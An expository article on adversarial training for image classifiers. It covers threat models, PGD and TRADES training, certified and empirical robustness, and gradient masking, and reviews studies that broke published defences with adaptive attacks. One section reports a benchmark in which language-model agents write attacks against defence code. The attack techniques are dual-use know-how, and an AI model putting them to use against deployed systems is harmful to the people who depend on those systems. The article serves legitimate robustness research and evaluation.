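# Benchmarks and Theoretical Guarantees for Adversarial Training

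## Adversarial training and what a robustness claim asserts

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models, most often image classifiers, resist inputs altered to cause errors. During training, an attack algorithm changes each example to raise the model's error, and the model learns from the changed version with the correct label. Researchers usually report the result as a single percentage, the model's "robust accuracy". Its meaning depends on which changes the attacker could make, how thoroughly researchers searched for harmful ones, and whether the number describes one finished model or the method that produced it.

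An adversarial example is an input altered, within stated limits, so that a model gets it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes little computation. It computes how the model's loss responds to each pixel, then moves every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that raises the loss. They also trained models on these examples. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, adversarial training reduced one kind of network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. The 17.9% figure applies only to FGSM, and Bai, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*, point out that models trained this way remained vulnerable to attacks that take several steps instead of one.

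### The threat model

A robustness figure needs a threat model, which specifies what an attacker knows, what they may change, and by how much. The standard case uses CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs in ten classes such as frogs, ships and trucks. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 whole numbers from 0 to 255. The attacker may raise or lower each number by at most 8, which is 8/255, or about 0.031, on a scale from 0 to 1.

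This limit is the perturbation radius, written ε. It bounds the largest change to any single value (the ℓ∞ norm of the change), so the permitted images fill a box around the original. The attacker also has full knowledge of the model, including its weights (the "white-box" setting). *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses these same conditions for its public leaderboard. It takes its values of ε from the literature, where researchers chose them so that the true label should stay the same throughout the box. It also acknowledges that resistance to such small changes is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. For example, a slightly rotated photograph usually lies far outside the box, so a claim at ε = 8/255 does not cover it.

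### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training in the form that most later work uses. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. They asked for weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, (x, y) for an image and its label drawn from the underlying distribution, S for the set of permitted changes, and L for the loss, which grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem of finding the most damaging permitted change to one image with the weights held fixed. The outer minimisation is the trainer's problem of adjusting the weights so that even the most damaging changes do little harm. If the value of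 the whole expression were close enough to zero, it would guarantee that almost no image has a permitted change that fools the model, and Mądry and colleagues present it as such a guarantee.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of useful size at every training step, so a search takes its place. The search is projected gradient descent (PGD). For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained as follows, with pixel values on the 0 to 255 scale:

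1. Draw a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Move each image to a random point in its box, within 8 of the original at every pixel value.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and shift every pixel value by 2 in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. Where a value has left the box, return it to the nearest edge. Do steps 3 and 4 seven times in all.
5. Compute the loss on the resulting images with the original labels, and adjust the weights to lower it.
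6. Go on to the next batch. An image that comes round again gets a new random start and a new attack, since the weights have changed in the meantime.

Seven steps of 2 cover 14 levels, nearly the full width of the box. They also require seven extra gradient computations per weight update, and Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, put the typical slowdown at more than tenfold.

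When Mądry and colleagues trained networks with single-step FGSM at large ε, the networks overfitted to the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces and showed no robustness to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes learned to predict the same class for every image.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images and found many distinct local maxima with very similar loss values and no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This is decent evidence that seven-step PGD is a good stand-in for the true maximum, but they concede that isolated, much higher peaks could exist where gradient searches rarely land. The outer minimisation is not fully justified either. Step 5 treats the altered image as fixed while the weights change, which a classical result, Danskin's theorem, justifies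 for smooth losses and exact maximisers. Networks with the usual ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through) are not smooth, and PGD finds only approximate maximisers. The remaining evidence is that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

PGD finds a perturbation whose loss is at most the worst-case loss, so PGD training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Reducing this bound does not necessarily reduce the worst-case loss itself. Certified training, a rival approach, minimises an upper bound instead.

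### TRADES

Zhang and colleagues derived TRADES, the best-known variant of PGD training, by writing robust error as the sum of natural error and "boundary error". Natural error is the share of inputs the model misclassifies without any alteration, and boundary error is the share it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. Reducing one can increase the other. In their toy example, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes is correct on every unaltered input, but its robust error is 100% because an attacker can make it misclassify any of them. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a lower robust error, 50%, because it is wrong on half the inputs whether or not they are altered.

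TRADES gives each kind of error its own term in the loss:

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ in the box of L(f(x), f(x′))

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second measures how much the model's output can change as the image moves within the box, and it does not involve the correct label. The inner search is again PGD, but it starts from x plus a tiny amount of random noise, because at x′ = x the change and its gradient are both zero and the search would not move.

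The weight 1/λ controls the trade-off between the two errors. When Zhang and colleagues raised 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 91.3% to 81.7%, while accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6%.

### A case with an exact answer

For a linear classifier the inner maximum needs no search. Let the score be w·x + b, let the label y be +1 or −1, and call y(w·x + b) the margin, which is positive when the prediction is correct. A change δ alters the margin by y(w·δ). The attacker does most damage by moving every coordinate the full distance ε against the sign of its weight (or with it, if y is −1). Each coordinate then costs ε times the absolute value of its weight, and the total is

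worst-case margin = y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁, the ℓ1 norm, is the sum of the absolute weights.

Suppose w = (2, −1), b = 0, x = (0.6, 0.4) and y = +1. The margin is 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8, and ‖w‖₁ is 3. With ε = 0.1, the worst permitted input is (0.5, 0.5), whose margin is 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5. This matches the formula, which gives 0.8 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.5. The formula also proves that no change of size ε can flip the prediction at this input as long as 3ε < 0.8, which means ε must be below about 0.267.

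The formula also explains how invisible changes can do so much. Lecture notes from MIT CSAIL make the point that the ℓ1 norm is usually large when the input has many dimensions. With 3,072 inputs and ε = 8/255, the attacker can shift a linear score by about 96 times the average absolute weight. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a linear model, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It erred on 1.6% of ordinary digits and on 99% of digits altered with ε = 0.25. For such a model adversarial training is exact too: one trains on the loss at the worst-case margin. (The loss as they print it multiplies the norm by y as well, which is correct only for y = +1.)

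The linear formula for the worst-case margin can fail when a network has hidden layers. A ReLU unit is linear on either side of its switching point, so a ReLU network is linear only within regions where no unit switches, and a box of permitted inputs may straddle a great many regions. Even a single unit can make the formula wrong. For example, if the margin at a one-number input x is 0.3 − 4·max(0, x − 0.5), then at x = 0.4 the hidden unit is off, the slope is zero, and the formula predicts a worst-case margin of 0.3 for every ε. But with ε = 0.2 the attacker can reach x = 0.6, where the unit is on and the margin is −0.1. In a real network the number of possible on-off patterns grows exponentially with the number of units, and finding the exact minimum margin is NP-hard. The alternatives are to search for bad inputs, which may miss some, or to compute a conservative bound, which may fail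 to certify inputs that are safe.

### Four accuracies

These two alternatives lead to different numbers, and the literature sometimes calls both of them robustness. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. True robust accuracy is the share for which the model is correct on every permitted change, and it is the number everyone would like to have. Empirical robust accuracy is the share still correct after a given set of attacks. Certified accuracy is the share for which someone has proved correctness for every permitted change. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, state how they line up:

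certified ≤ true ≤ empirical

If a proof shows that the model is correct everywhere in an input's box, the input counts towards true robust accuracy. It also counts towards empirical robust accuracy, because no attack confined to the box can succeed. The converses do not hold, since an input can survive every attack tried even if the model is wrong somewhere in the box, and the model can be correct everywhere in the box without a proof. If 530 of 1,000 test images survive every attack tried and 400 have proofs, true robust accuracy lies between 40% and 53%, and the other 130 survivors are undecided.

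The ordering holds only for the same model, test inputs and threat model. It also needs a small qualification for statistical certificates because, as *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) defines them, they may wrongly pass a non-robust input with a small preset probability.

How far the empirical figure sits above the truth depends on the attack. Zhang and colleagues tested one TRADES model (1/λ = 6, with a larger network than the ResNet-18) against several attacks at ε = 0.031:

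| Attack on the same model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 84.92% |
| L-BFGS | 81.58% |
| C&W | 81.24% |
| DeepFool | 61.38% |
| MI-FGSM | 57.95% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 56.61% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 56.43% |

Every row is a valid upper bound on true robust accuracy, but only the lowest is of much interest. The small drop in accuracy between 20 and 1,000 steps suggests that more steps of this kind of PGD would lower it only slightly, though a different kind of attack might lower it further. Certified lower bounds can also be loose. Croce and colleagues leave certificates out of their leaderboard because proofs often understate robustness by a wide margin, especially for models not trained for certification.

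### What a guarantee can cover

The word "guarantee" turns up in this literature for statements of quite different reach.

A guarantee for one input is a proof that a particular trained model scores the correct class higher than every other class throughout the box around a particular image. Li and colleagues express this as minimising the correct class's margin over the box, and the image is certified if the smallest margin is positive. The linear example above is a guarantee of this kind. The proof covers every perturbation the threat model allows, but only for that image. In use, the correct label is unknown, so the proof shows only that the prediction cannot change within the box, and the prediction may still be wrong.

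A guarantee for one trained model concerns its robust error over a whole distribution of inputs. Proofs for individual inputs can provide one when combined with statistics. If a model has certificates on about half of 10,000 independent test images, its certified accuracy on the distribution is within about one percentage point of the measured share, at 95% confidence, provided nobody used those images to choose the model. The main theorem behind TRADES instead bounds the robust error of any two-class classifier, over any distribution, by its ordinary loss plus the expected worst-case drift within the box. However, the drift term contains the same maximum that nobody can compute. When Zhang and colleagues checked how tight the bound was, they estimated the term with 20-step PGD, which can underestimate it, so the resulting number is not a guaranteed bound.

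The most ambitious kind of guarantee is for a training algorithm. It would establish, before any model exists, that given a stated number of training examples from a distribution of a stated type, the procedure will, with high probability, return a model whose robust error is below a stated level. It has to cover whichever model training produces, so it must account for both the random sample of data and the behaviour of the optimiser. Proving that a robust model exists is not enough because, as Goodfellow and colleagues noted early on, a large enough network can represent practically any function, including robust ones, and this does not show whether training will find one. PGD training as Mądry and colleagues describe it has no guarantee of this sort.

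### Models and algorithms

Similarly, some benchmarks measure how robust each trained model is, while others compare training algorithms to find which tend to produce better models. A ranking of trained models does not show which algorithms those are.

RobustBench ranks models using AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks run without tuning. In the snapshot that accompanied its description, two models from a single paper ranked first and third for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The first reached 66.56% robust accuracy with extra training data, and the third reached 64.58% without extra data and with a different architecture. The ranking is useful for choosing a network to download, but the two-point gap is not a good measure of the training method because the models differ in both data and architecture.

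Comparing robustness figures collected from different papers can mislead when the figures were measured under different attacks. The survey by Bai and colleagues includes a table that lists TRADES at 84.03% on CIFAR-10 and standard PGD training at 45.80%. The table also lists the attacks, which are C&W for TRADES and 20-step PGD for standard PGD training. Zhang and colleagues report the same 84.03% under C&W for their TRADES model with 1/λ = 1, but that model scores 49.14% under 20-step PGD. Using 20-step PGD for both methods reduces the TRADES lead from about 38 points to about 3.

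Even with the attack held fixed, it is unclear which model should represent the algorithm. Zhang and colleagues measured a PGD-trained network at 87.30% accuracy on clean inputs and 47.04% under attack. TRADES with 1/λ = 6 is nearly 10 points more accurate under attack but more than 2 points less accurate on clean inputs. With 1/λ = 1, it is 1.3 points more accurate on clean inputs and 2.1 points more accurate under attack. The second comparison shows a much smaller gain in robustness, but it seems to me the fairer test of the method because TRADES achieves that gain without losing clean accuracy.

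Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, raise the same objection to research on certified training, where researchers have usually tuned a new method by hand until one configuration compares well with the previous best. A fair test would have to give each algorithm the same data, architecture and tuning effort, and compare the whole range of trade-offs each can reach.

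## Testing defences with attacks

Researchers usually support a robustness claim by running one or more attacks on a trained model and reporting the share of test images it still classifies correctly. This method is popular because it is practical. PGD requires only running a network and computing its gradients, so it works on networks far too large for a proof, and a 20-step attack takes about 20 forward and backward passes per image. Some attacks don't need gradients. A successful attack is also easy to verify, because anyone can run the model on the altered image and check that the answer is wrong and the change is within ε.

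A failed attack is harder to interpret than a successful one. An adversarial example proves that the model is not robust on that image, but a search can fail even when such an example exists. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) observe in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that no method does. Empirical robust accuracy counts an image as robust if the model still classifies it correctly after the attack, so any weakness in the attack (too few steps, a badly chosen loss, a bug) can only raise the reported number.

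Several attacks test a defence better than one if researchers combine the results image by image. Suppose attack A fools a model on images 1 to 4 out of ten, and attack B fools it on images 4 to 7. Accuracy is 60% under each attack, so the average is also 60%, but the model withstands both attacks on only three images, so the correct figure is 30%.

### Gradient masking

Most strong attacks follow the gradient of the loss, so a defence can score well through gradient masking, which makes that gradient useless to the attack without removing the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues use the narrower term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that results from a defence's design, and they trace it to several causes.

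Non-differentiable steps in a defence can hinder gradient-based attacks. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels the value 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the string unchanged and occasionally flips a digit, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. JPEG compression causes a similar problem. Athalye and colleagues responded with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), an attack that runs the real defence in the forward pass and substitutes a smooth approximation only when computing the gradient. If a preprocessing step returns nearly the same image it received, the approximation can be the identity function. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong and the attack may need more steps, but it usually succeeds. It works far less well if the approximation is used in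 the forward pass too.

Randomness also makes gradients unreliable. Stochastic activation pruning switches off a random selection of neurons each time the network runs, so a gradient computed on one run may be a poor guide to the next. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) addresses this by averaging the gradient over many random draws before each step. Using EOT with ten draws per step, Athalye and colleagues reduced the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at ε = 0.031. The defence's original evaluation had used an attack with a single gradient step.

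The gradient can also vanish or explode numerically. This often happens when a defence feeds the output of one network evaluation into the next many times over, but a much simpler change can have the same effect. Take a two-class network whose logits (the raw class scores) are 3 for the correct class and 2 for the wrong one. The probability of the wrong class is 1/(1 + e¹), or about 0.27. For the standard cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the image x is

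∇L = p_wrong · ∇(z_wrong − z_correct)

where p_wrong is that probability and the z's are the logits. Now multiply every logit by 1,000. The larger logit is still the larger, so no prediction changes on any input, and the adversarial examples are exactly the same as before. But the gap is now 1,000 and p_wrong is about e^−1000, or roughly 10^−434. The smallest positive number in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic is about 10^−324, so the computer stores zero. The gradient is then zero as well, and PGD has no direction in which to move. It would report accuracy close to the clean figure for a network with no robustness at all.

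An attacker who knows about the scaling can maximise the logit difference z_wrong − z_correct instead. Multiplying by 1,000 does not change the sign of this difference's gradient, so PGD takes the same steps as it would on the original network.

Athalye and colleagues list symptoms that should make researchers suspicious:

- A one-step attack beats a multi-step attack.
- An attack without access to the gradients beats one that has them.
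- Random sampling inside the box finds adversarial examples where gradient search found none.
- A much larger ε does not produce many more errors.
- Some images survive even with no limit on the change, although an attacker could then replace the picture entirely.

The original evaluation of thermometer encoding contained evidence that the direct attack was too weak. Adversarial examples made on a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the direct attack, which had full knowledge of the model, reduced it only to 80%. The checks are useful, but Athalye and colleagues say they may miss some cases.

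### The re-evaluations of 2018 and 2020

Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that were presented as robust to white-box attacks but had no proof of robustness. One of the nine was a method for detecting adversarial inputs that its authors did not intend as a defence. Athalye and colleagues left out two papers with provable claims and one with a claim of robustness only against attackers without access to the model. They then attacked each of the nine within the threat model its authors had chosen.

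Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these completely and Defense-GAN partially, with a 45% success rate on MNIST. Since the nine make up a whole category at one conference, the result is decent evidence about the state of the field in 2018.

Two years later Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, repeated the exercise on thirteen defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Tramèr and colleagues found that the share of defence papers that included an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the particular defence, had risen from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, counts only three of the thirteen without one. Better attacks still reduced the accuracy of all thirteen defences substantially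 below the original claims. Researchers behind twelve of the defences replied and confirmed the results.

The following cases from the two studies have a figure both before and after. They use CIFAR-10 except where the table names another dataset.

| Defence | Re-tested | Accuracy in original evaluation | Accuracy under new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 2018 | 80% | 30% |
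| PixelDefend | 2018 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | 2018 | 32.8% | 0% |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 2020 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 2020 | 57% | 5% |
| Ensemble diversity (ε = 0.01) | 2020 | 48% | 0% |
| Mixup inference with adversarial training | 2020 | 57% | 43.9% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, detectors only | 2020 | 55% | 37% |

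Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas and dropped any they expected to fail in the same way as one already chosen. They reported every defence they had initially selected, and all thirteen failed. This shows that peer review plus an attempted adaptive attack was weak protection against publishing a flawed defence. They did not choose the defences at random, so the result does not estimate how often published defences fail.

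The ensemble-diversity defence trains several networks to make diverse predictions, and it did not seem to mask gradients. The original evaluation ran several similar attacks for ten steps each. When Tramèr and colleagues tripled PGD's step size, accuracy fell from 48% to 26%. Running 250 steps reduced it to 10%, and repeating the attack three times per image reduced it to 7%. A different attack, which did not exist when the defence was published, reduced accuracy to zero.

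Other evaluations had used the wrong objective. One defence changed the training loss to push the network's output towards a target vector for the correct class. Tramèr and colleagues reduced its accuracy to under 0.5% by attacking the distance to that vector directly instead of the cross-entropy. The asymmetrical defence in the table can also run with a base classifier, whose answer it accepts only if the detector for that class agrees. The original attack on this version was designed to fool the classifier and every detector at once. An attacker needs to fool only the detector for the class the model wrongly predicts, and an attack that did this reduced accuracy from 30% to 11%. In general, the successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers.

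k-Winners-Take-All, by contrast, masks gradients on purpose. It sets all but the largest activations in each layer to zero, so tiny changes in the input make the output jump. Tramèr and colleagues estimated a smoothed gradient from 20,000 small perturbations of the input and followed that.

Of the nine defences from 2018, the two whose claims held were both forms of adversarial training. PGD training kept 47% accuracy at ε = 0.031. Its original evaluation had already included all the checks for obfuscated gradients, and the defence adds no component that would interfere with an attack. Cascade adversarial training, which prepares some of its adversarial examples on an earlier network, kept only 15% at ε = 0.015, where PGD training keeps over 70%. Its claim held because its original evaluation had used a strong attack and reported the poor result, so a claim that held is little evidence that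 the defence is strong.

Much of the robustness left after the 2020 attacks also came from adversarial training. Mixup inference, which averages predictions over blends of the input with other images, had 43.9% accuracy under attack, against 42.5% for the adversarially trained network underneath. Some additions reduced robustness. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training ended at 30%, well below PGD training alone, because the network had trained against a weak attack designed for the encoding and had not learned to resist a stronger one. ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, kept 15% even without adversarial training. Removing this preprocessing step did not help the attack, so the network itself had apparently learned some robustness.

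Newer defences have followed the same pattern. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a single-author review, describes 2025 work by Kassis and colleagues on defences that use diffusion models (image generators that work by removing noise) to clean an input before classification. Earlier tests had used incorrect gradients through the diffusion process and too few random draws. When Kassis and colleagues corrected both, the claimed robustness collapsed, even for versions that take a majority vote over several cleaned copies.

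### Misleading results from adversarial training

Adversarial training fared well in these studies, but it can produce a model that resists only the attack used in training. The clearest case is single-step training, which is attractive because it needs one gradient computation where standard PGD training needs seven. Later work showed that the failure Mądry and colleagues had seen with FGSM training can be sudden. Training can go well for several epochs (passes through the data) before robustness to multi-step attacks collapses, while the network still resists the single-step attack. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. In an experiment in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025), it began at the ninth epoch of training with ε = 16/255.

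A network can achieve this by bending its decision boundary around the places where FGSM lands, which lowers its training loss and is much easier than becoming robust throughout the box. Suppose that, along FGSM's direction, the loss is 0.2 at the original image, rises to 3 halfway to the edge of the box, and falls to 0.1 at the edge. FGSM jumps straight to the edge and finds a harmless image, while PGD takes smaller steps and finds the peak.

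Lin's account of how the collapse begins is consistent with this. Some training images altered to mislead the network fail to do so. Training on them distorts the decision boundary further, which produces more such images. Lin reports that suppressing them prevents the collapse. The collapse is easy to detect, since a multi-step attack on held-out images during training reveals it at once.

Masking in TRADES is harder to spot because TRADES already trains with a multi-step attack. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained the same ResNet-18 several times on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, changing only the random seed. Two of the runs came out as follows:

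| Run | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

The unstable run has higher accuracy than the other on clean data and under PGD, but only about half the other's accuracy under AutoAttack. Most of the difference comes from Square Attack, the attack in AutoAttack that uses random search instead of gradients. A gradient-free attack did far better than a gradient-based one, which is one of the symptoms listed in 2018.

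How often the problem occurs depends heavily on the settings. Li, Liang and colleagues counted a run as unstable if its PGD accuracy exceeded its Square Attack accuracy by at least 8 points. On CIFAR-100 with a batch size of 256, all ten runs were unstable at 1/λ = 1, seven of ten at 1/λ = 3, and none at 1/λ = 6. Smaller batches and higher learning rates made instability more common. When Li, Liang and colleagues lowered the learning rate during training, as many researchers do, all three runs at 1/λ = 3 were stable, but all three at 1/λ = 1 were still unstable. On CIFAR-10, only one of six runs was unstable at 1/λ = 1, and none of six at either higher value.

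The finding does not undermine the familiar CIFAR-10 results with 1/λ = 6. The comparison at 1/λ = 1 warrants some caution, however, because TRADES beat standard PGD training by only about 2 points under 20-step PGD, and a masked run could produce a gap of that size. Nothing indicates that Zhang and colleagues' model was such a run, and they used a different network.

Li, Liang and colleagues trace the problem to the second term of the TRADES loss, which compares the outputs for the clean and altered images and ignores the correct label. In unstable runs, the network sometimes classified the altered training images more accurately than the clean ones, a sign that the perturbations no longer worked as attacks. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) had raised the same concern in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* about logit pairing, an older family of defences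 that also penalised differences between the two sets of outputs.

To detect the problem during training, they computed a score at the point where the attack stopped. The score uses the gradient there to estimate how much further the loss could rise if the attack moved to the best corner of the box. A high score means that the attack has not converged. Whenever the score passed a threshold, they added random noise to the images in the next ten batches. Under the same seeds, this raised average AutoAttack accuracy from 12.9% to 20.0%, about the level of the regular runs. However, the score is also zero when the gradient is zero, so it would not flag the network with logits multiplied by 1,000.

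### Measuring the attacks

An attack can also be weak because of a poor implementation. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises AttackBench, a benchmark that ranks attacks instead of defences. It covers 102 gradient-based attacks on nine networks, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. AttackBench limits every attack to the same number of forward and backward passes and keeps the best adversarial example found at any point, whereas many libraries return the result of the last step.

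AttackBench scores an attack by plotting the model's accuracy against the size of the permitted change. It draws a second curve from the best result that any of the attacks achieved at each size. The closer an attack's curve lies to this combined curve, the higher its "optimality", which runs from 0 to 1. The final score is an average over the networks.

A small group of attacks did consistently well, among them APGD, a version of PGD that is part of AutoAttack. But the results depended on the implementation. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in the public library AdvLib and 26% in another, ART. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. Some implementations crashed or mishandled labels. Two laboratories could therefore test the same model with APGD and reach very different estimates of its robustness.

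AttackBench's optimality score compares an attack with a reference curve made from the best results of known attacks. An attack can therefore score 1 and still miss adversarial examples that no attack in the collection finds. This means that a high score does not show that a test is good enough, although AttackBench can still identify poor tests.

Building an adaptive attack takes skill, and Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) created *AutoAdvExBench* to test whether language-model agents, which can read files and write and run code, could do it. Starting from 612,495 preprints, they filtered down to 211 papers with distinct image defences and public code. They spent a few hours trying to reproduce each paper and succeeded with 46, which gave 51 working implementations. Most of the others failed because they depended on outdated libraries or lacked instructions. They also added 24 defences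 rewritten for a self-study course, where the code is short and clean.

The agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions within the permitted ε. It first gets the defence to run, then makes it differentiable, tries a one-step attack, and extends that to a multi-step attack. An attack succeeds if it reduces accuracy to less than half of the clean accuracy. This criterion is stricter than the one in the 2020 re-evaluation, where mixup inference counted as broken after its accuracy fell from 57% to 43.9%.

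The ICML 2025 version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports that the best combination of agents broke 87% of the course exercises but only 37% of the real defences. The best single model it names, Claude Opus 4, broke 79% and 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke almost as many exercises (75%) but only 13% of the real defences, so success on tidy exercises is a poor predictor of success on research code.

In an earlier round of experiments, an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in the required form, made 22 differentiable, mounted a working one-step attack on 13 and completed a multi-step attack on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that this version did not have. Much of the difficulty was therefore in software engineering. When the obstacle was gradient masking, the agents could take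 steps along the gradient but did not work out why those steps failed.

These scores come from experiments published in 2025 and probably understate what current agents can do. In language-model security, *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents designed attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, though only with full access to the target model's gradients.

### The case for adaptive attacks, and what they cost

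Tramèr and colleagues argue for adaptive attacks with an informal "no free lunch" principle: for any given attack, somebody can build a defence that stops it without being robust. For example, multiplying a model's logits by 1,000 stops PGD with cross-entropy loss but doesn't make the model robust. A fixed set of attacks is therefore at best a sanity check, since a defence may defeat it by accident or because its designers tuned against it. They also had some direct evidence from AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that had been run on four of the thirteen defences they studied. On two of those four, AutoAttack succeeded only partially, while their own attacks broke the defence completely. AutoAttack also could not be applied directly to defences that detect and reject suspicious inputs.

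Their further claim, that no automated tool will ever evaluate defences comprehensively, does not follow from the principle. The principle applies to an attack fixed in advance, whereas an agent that reads a defence's code and writes a new attack for it is doing what the human experts did. Whether agents can do this reliably is an empirical question, but their 37% success rate against real defences is already well above zero.

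Attacking defences still takes a lot of expert time. The thirteen attacks of 2020 took four of the field's most experienced researchers two months. Carlini thinks that few researchers have this skill and that many reviewers cannot tell a good evaluation from a bad one, while each major conference receives between 50 and 100 defence papers. A team that has spent six months on a defence also has no incentive to break it, because a broken defence is hard to publish. The agents in *AutoAdvExBench* cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so even a moderately competent one could screen submissions before anyone relies on the authors' own tests.

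Adaptive results are also hard to compare, because each figure comes from a different attack and more effort on the attack lowers the figure. If one team reports 55% robust accuracy after a week of work and another reports 48% after two months, the second model may well be more robust. Readers cannot correct for this because there is no standard measure of effort. Adaptive attacks are better for testing whether a particular claim is false, but ranking many models requires running the same attack on all of them, which overrates those that happen to resist it.

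## Shared leaderboards and standard attack suites

A public ranking of defences needs one test that works reasonably well on every model. Croce and colleagues review several early attempts. NeurIPS competitions in 2017 and 2018 identified the best defences only as of their deadlines. The DEEPSEC benchmark averaged accuracy over attacks instead of taking the worst case. RobustML collected adaptive attacks from volunteers but ran no test of its own, and too few volunteers took part. RobustBench, which Croce and colleagues launched in 2020, runs a fixed suite of attacks on every entry, restricts which models may enter, and lets outsiders correct the scores.

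### AutoAttack

The suite is AutoAttack, by Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein. Its four attacks are:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss. APGD is a version of PGD that sets its own step size.
- APGD with the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, which does not depend on the scale of the logits.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer and succeeds if that change is within ε. AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which aims at particular wrong classes.
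- Square Attack, which changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help. It needs only the model's output scores.

The attacks run in this order, each on the images the network still classifies correctly. The RobustBench documentation by Croce and colleagues includes a small example with only the two APGD attacks. Before the attacks, a network by Carmon and colleagues classified 46 of 50 CIFAR-10 images correctly. APGD with cross-entropy fooled it on 19 of the 46, and APGD with DLR fooled it on one of the remaining 27, leaving 26 of the 50 images, or 52%, correctly classified. An ordinary PGD attack from a public library had left 58%.

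Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, explain how APGD adjusts its step size. The first step has size 2ε, enough to cross the box of allowed perturbations. Each later move combines three quarters of the new gradient step with one quarter of the previous move, which smooths the path. In a run of 100 steps, APGD checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the highest loss has not improved since. After each halving, the search restarts from the best point so far. APGD therefore explores the whole box at first, then makes small improvements around its best result.

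The DLR loss avoids the vanishing gradient that cross-entropy suffers when a defence scales up the logits. The formula is

DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. The numerator compares the correct class with its strongest rival, so the loss is negative while the model is right and positive once it is wrong. If the logits are 3, 2 and 0 and the first class is correct, the loss is −(3 − 2)/(3 − 0) = −1/3. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 gives −1,000/3,000, which is again −1/3. The factor cancels for every input, so the gradient stays the same too. The denominator uses the third-largest logit because with the second-largest the fraction would equal −1 on every correctly classified image, and the attack would have no slope to follow.

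The plain logit difference also works with a constant factor. But if a defence multiplies the logits by a factor that varies with the input, an attack on the plain difference could raise its loss by moving to where the factor is small, without getting any closer to a wrong answer. The DLR loss cancels both kinds of factor.

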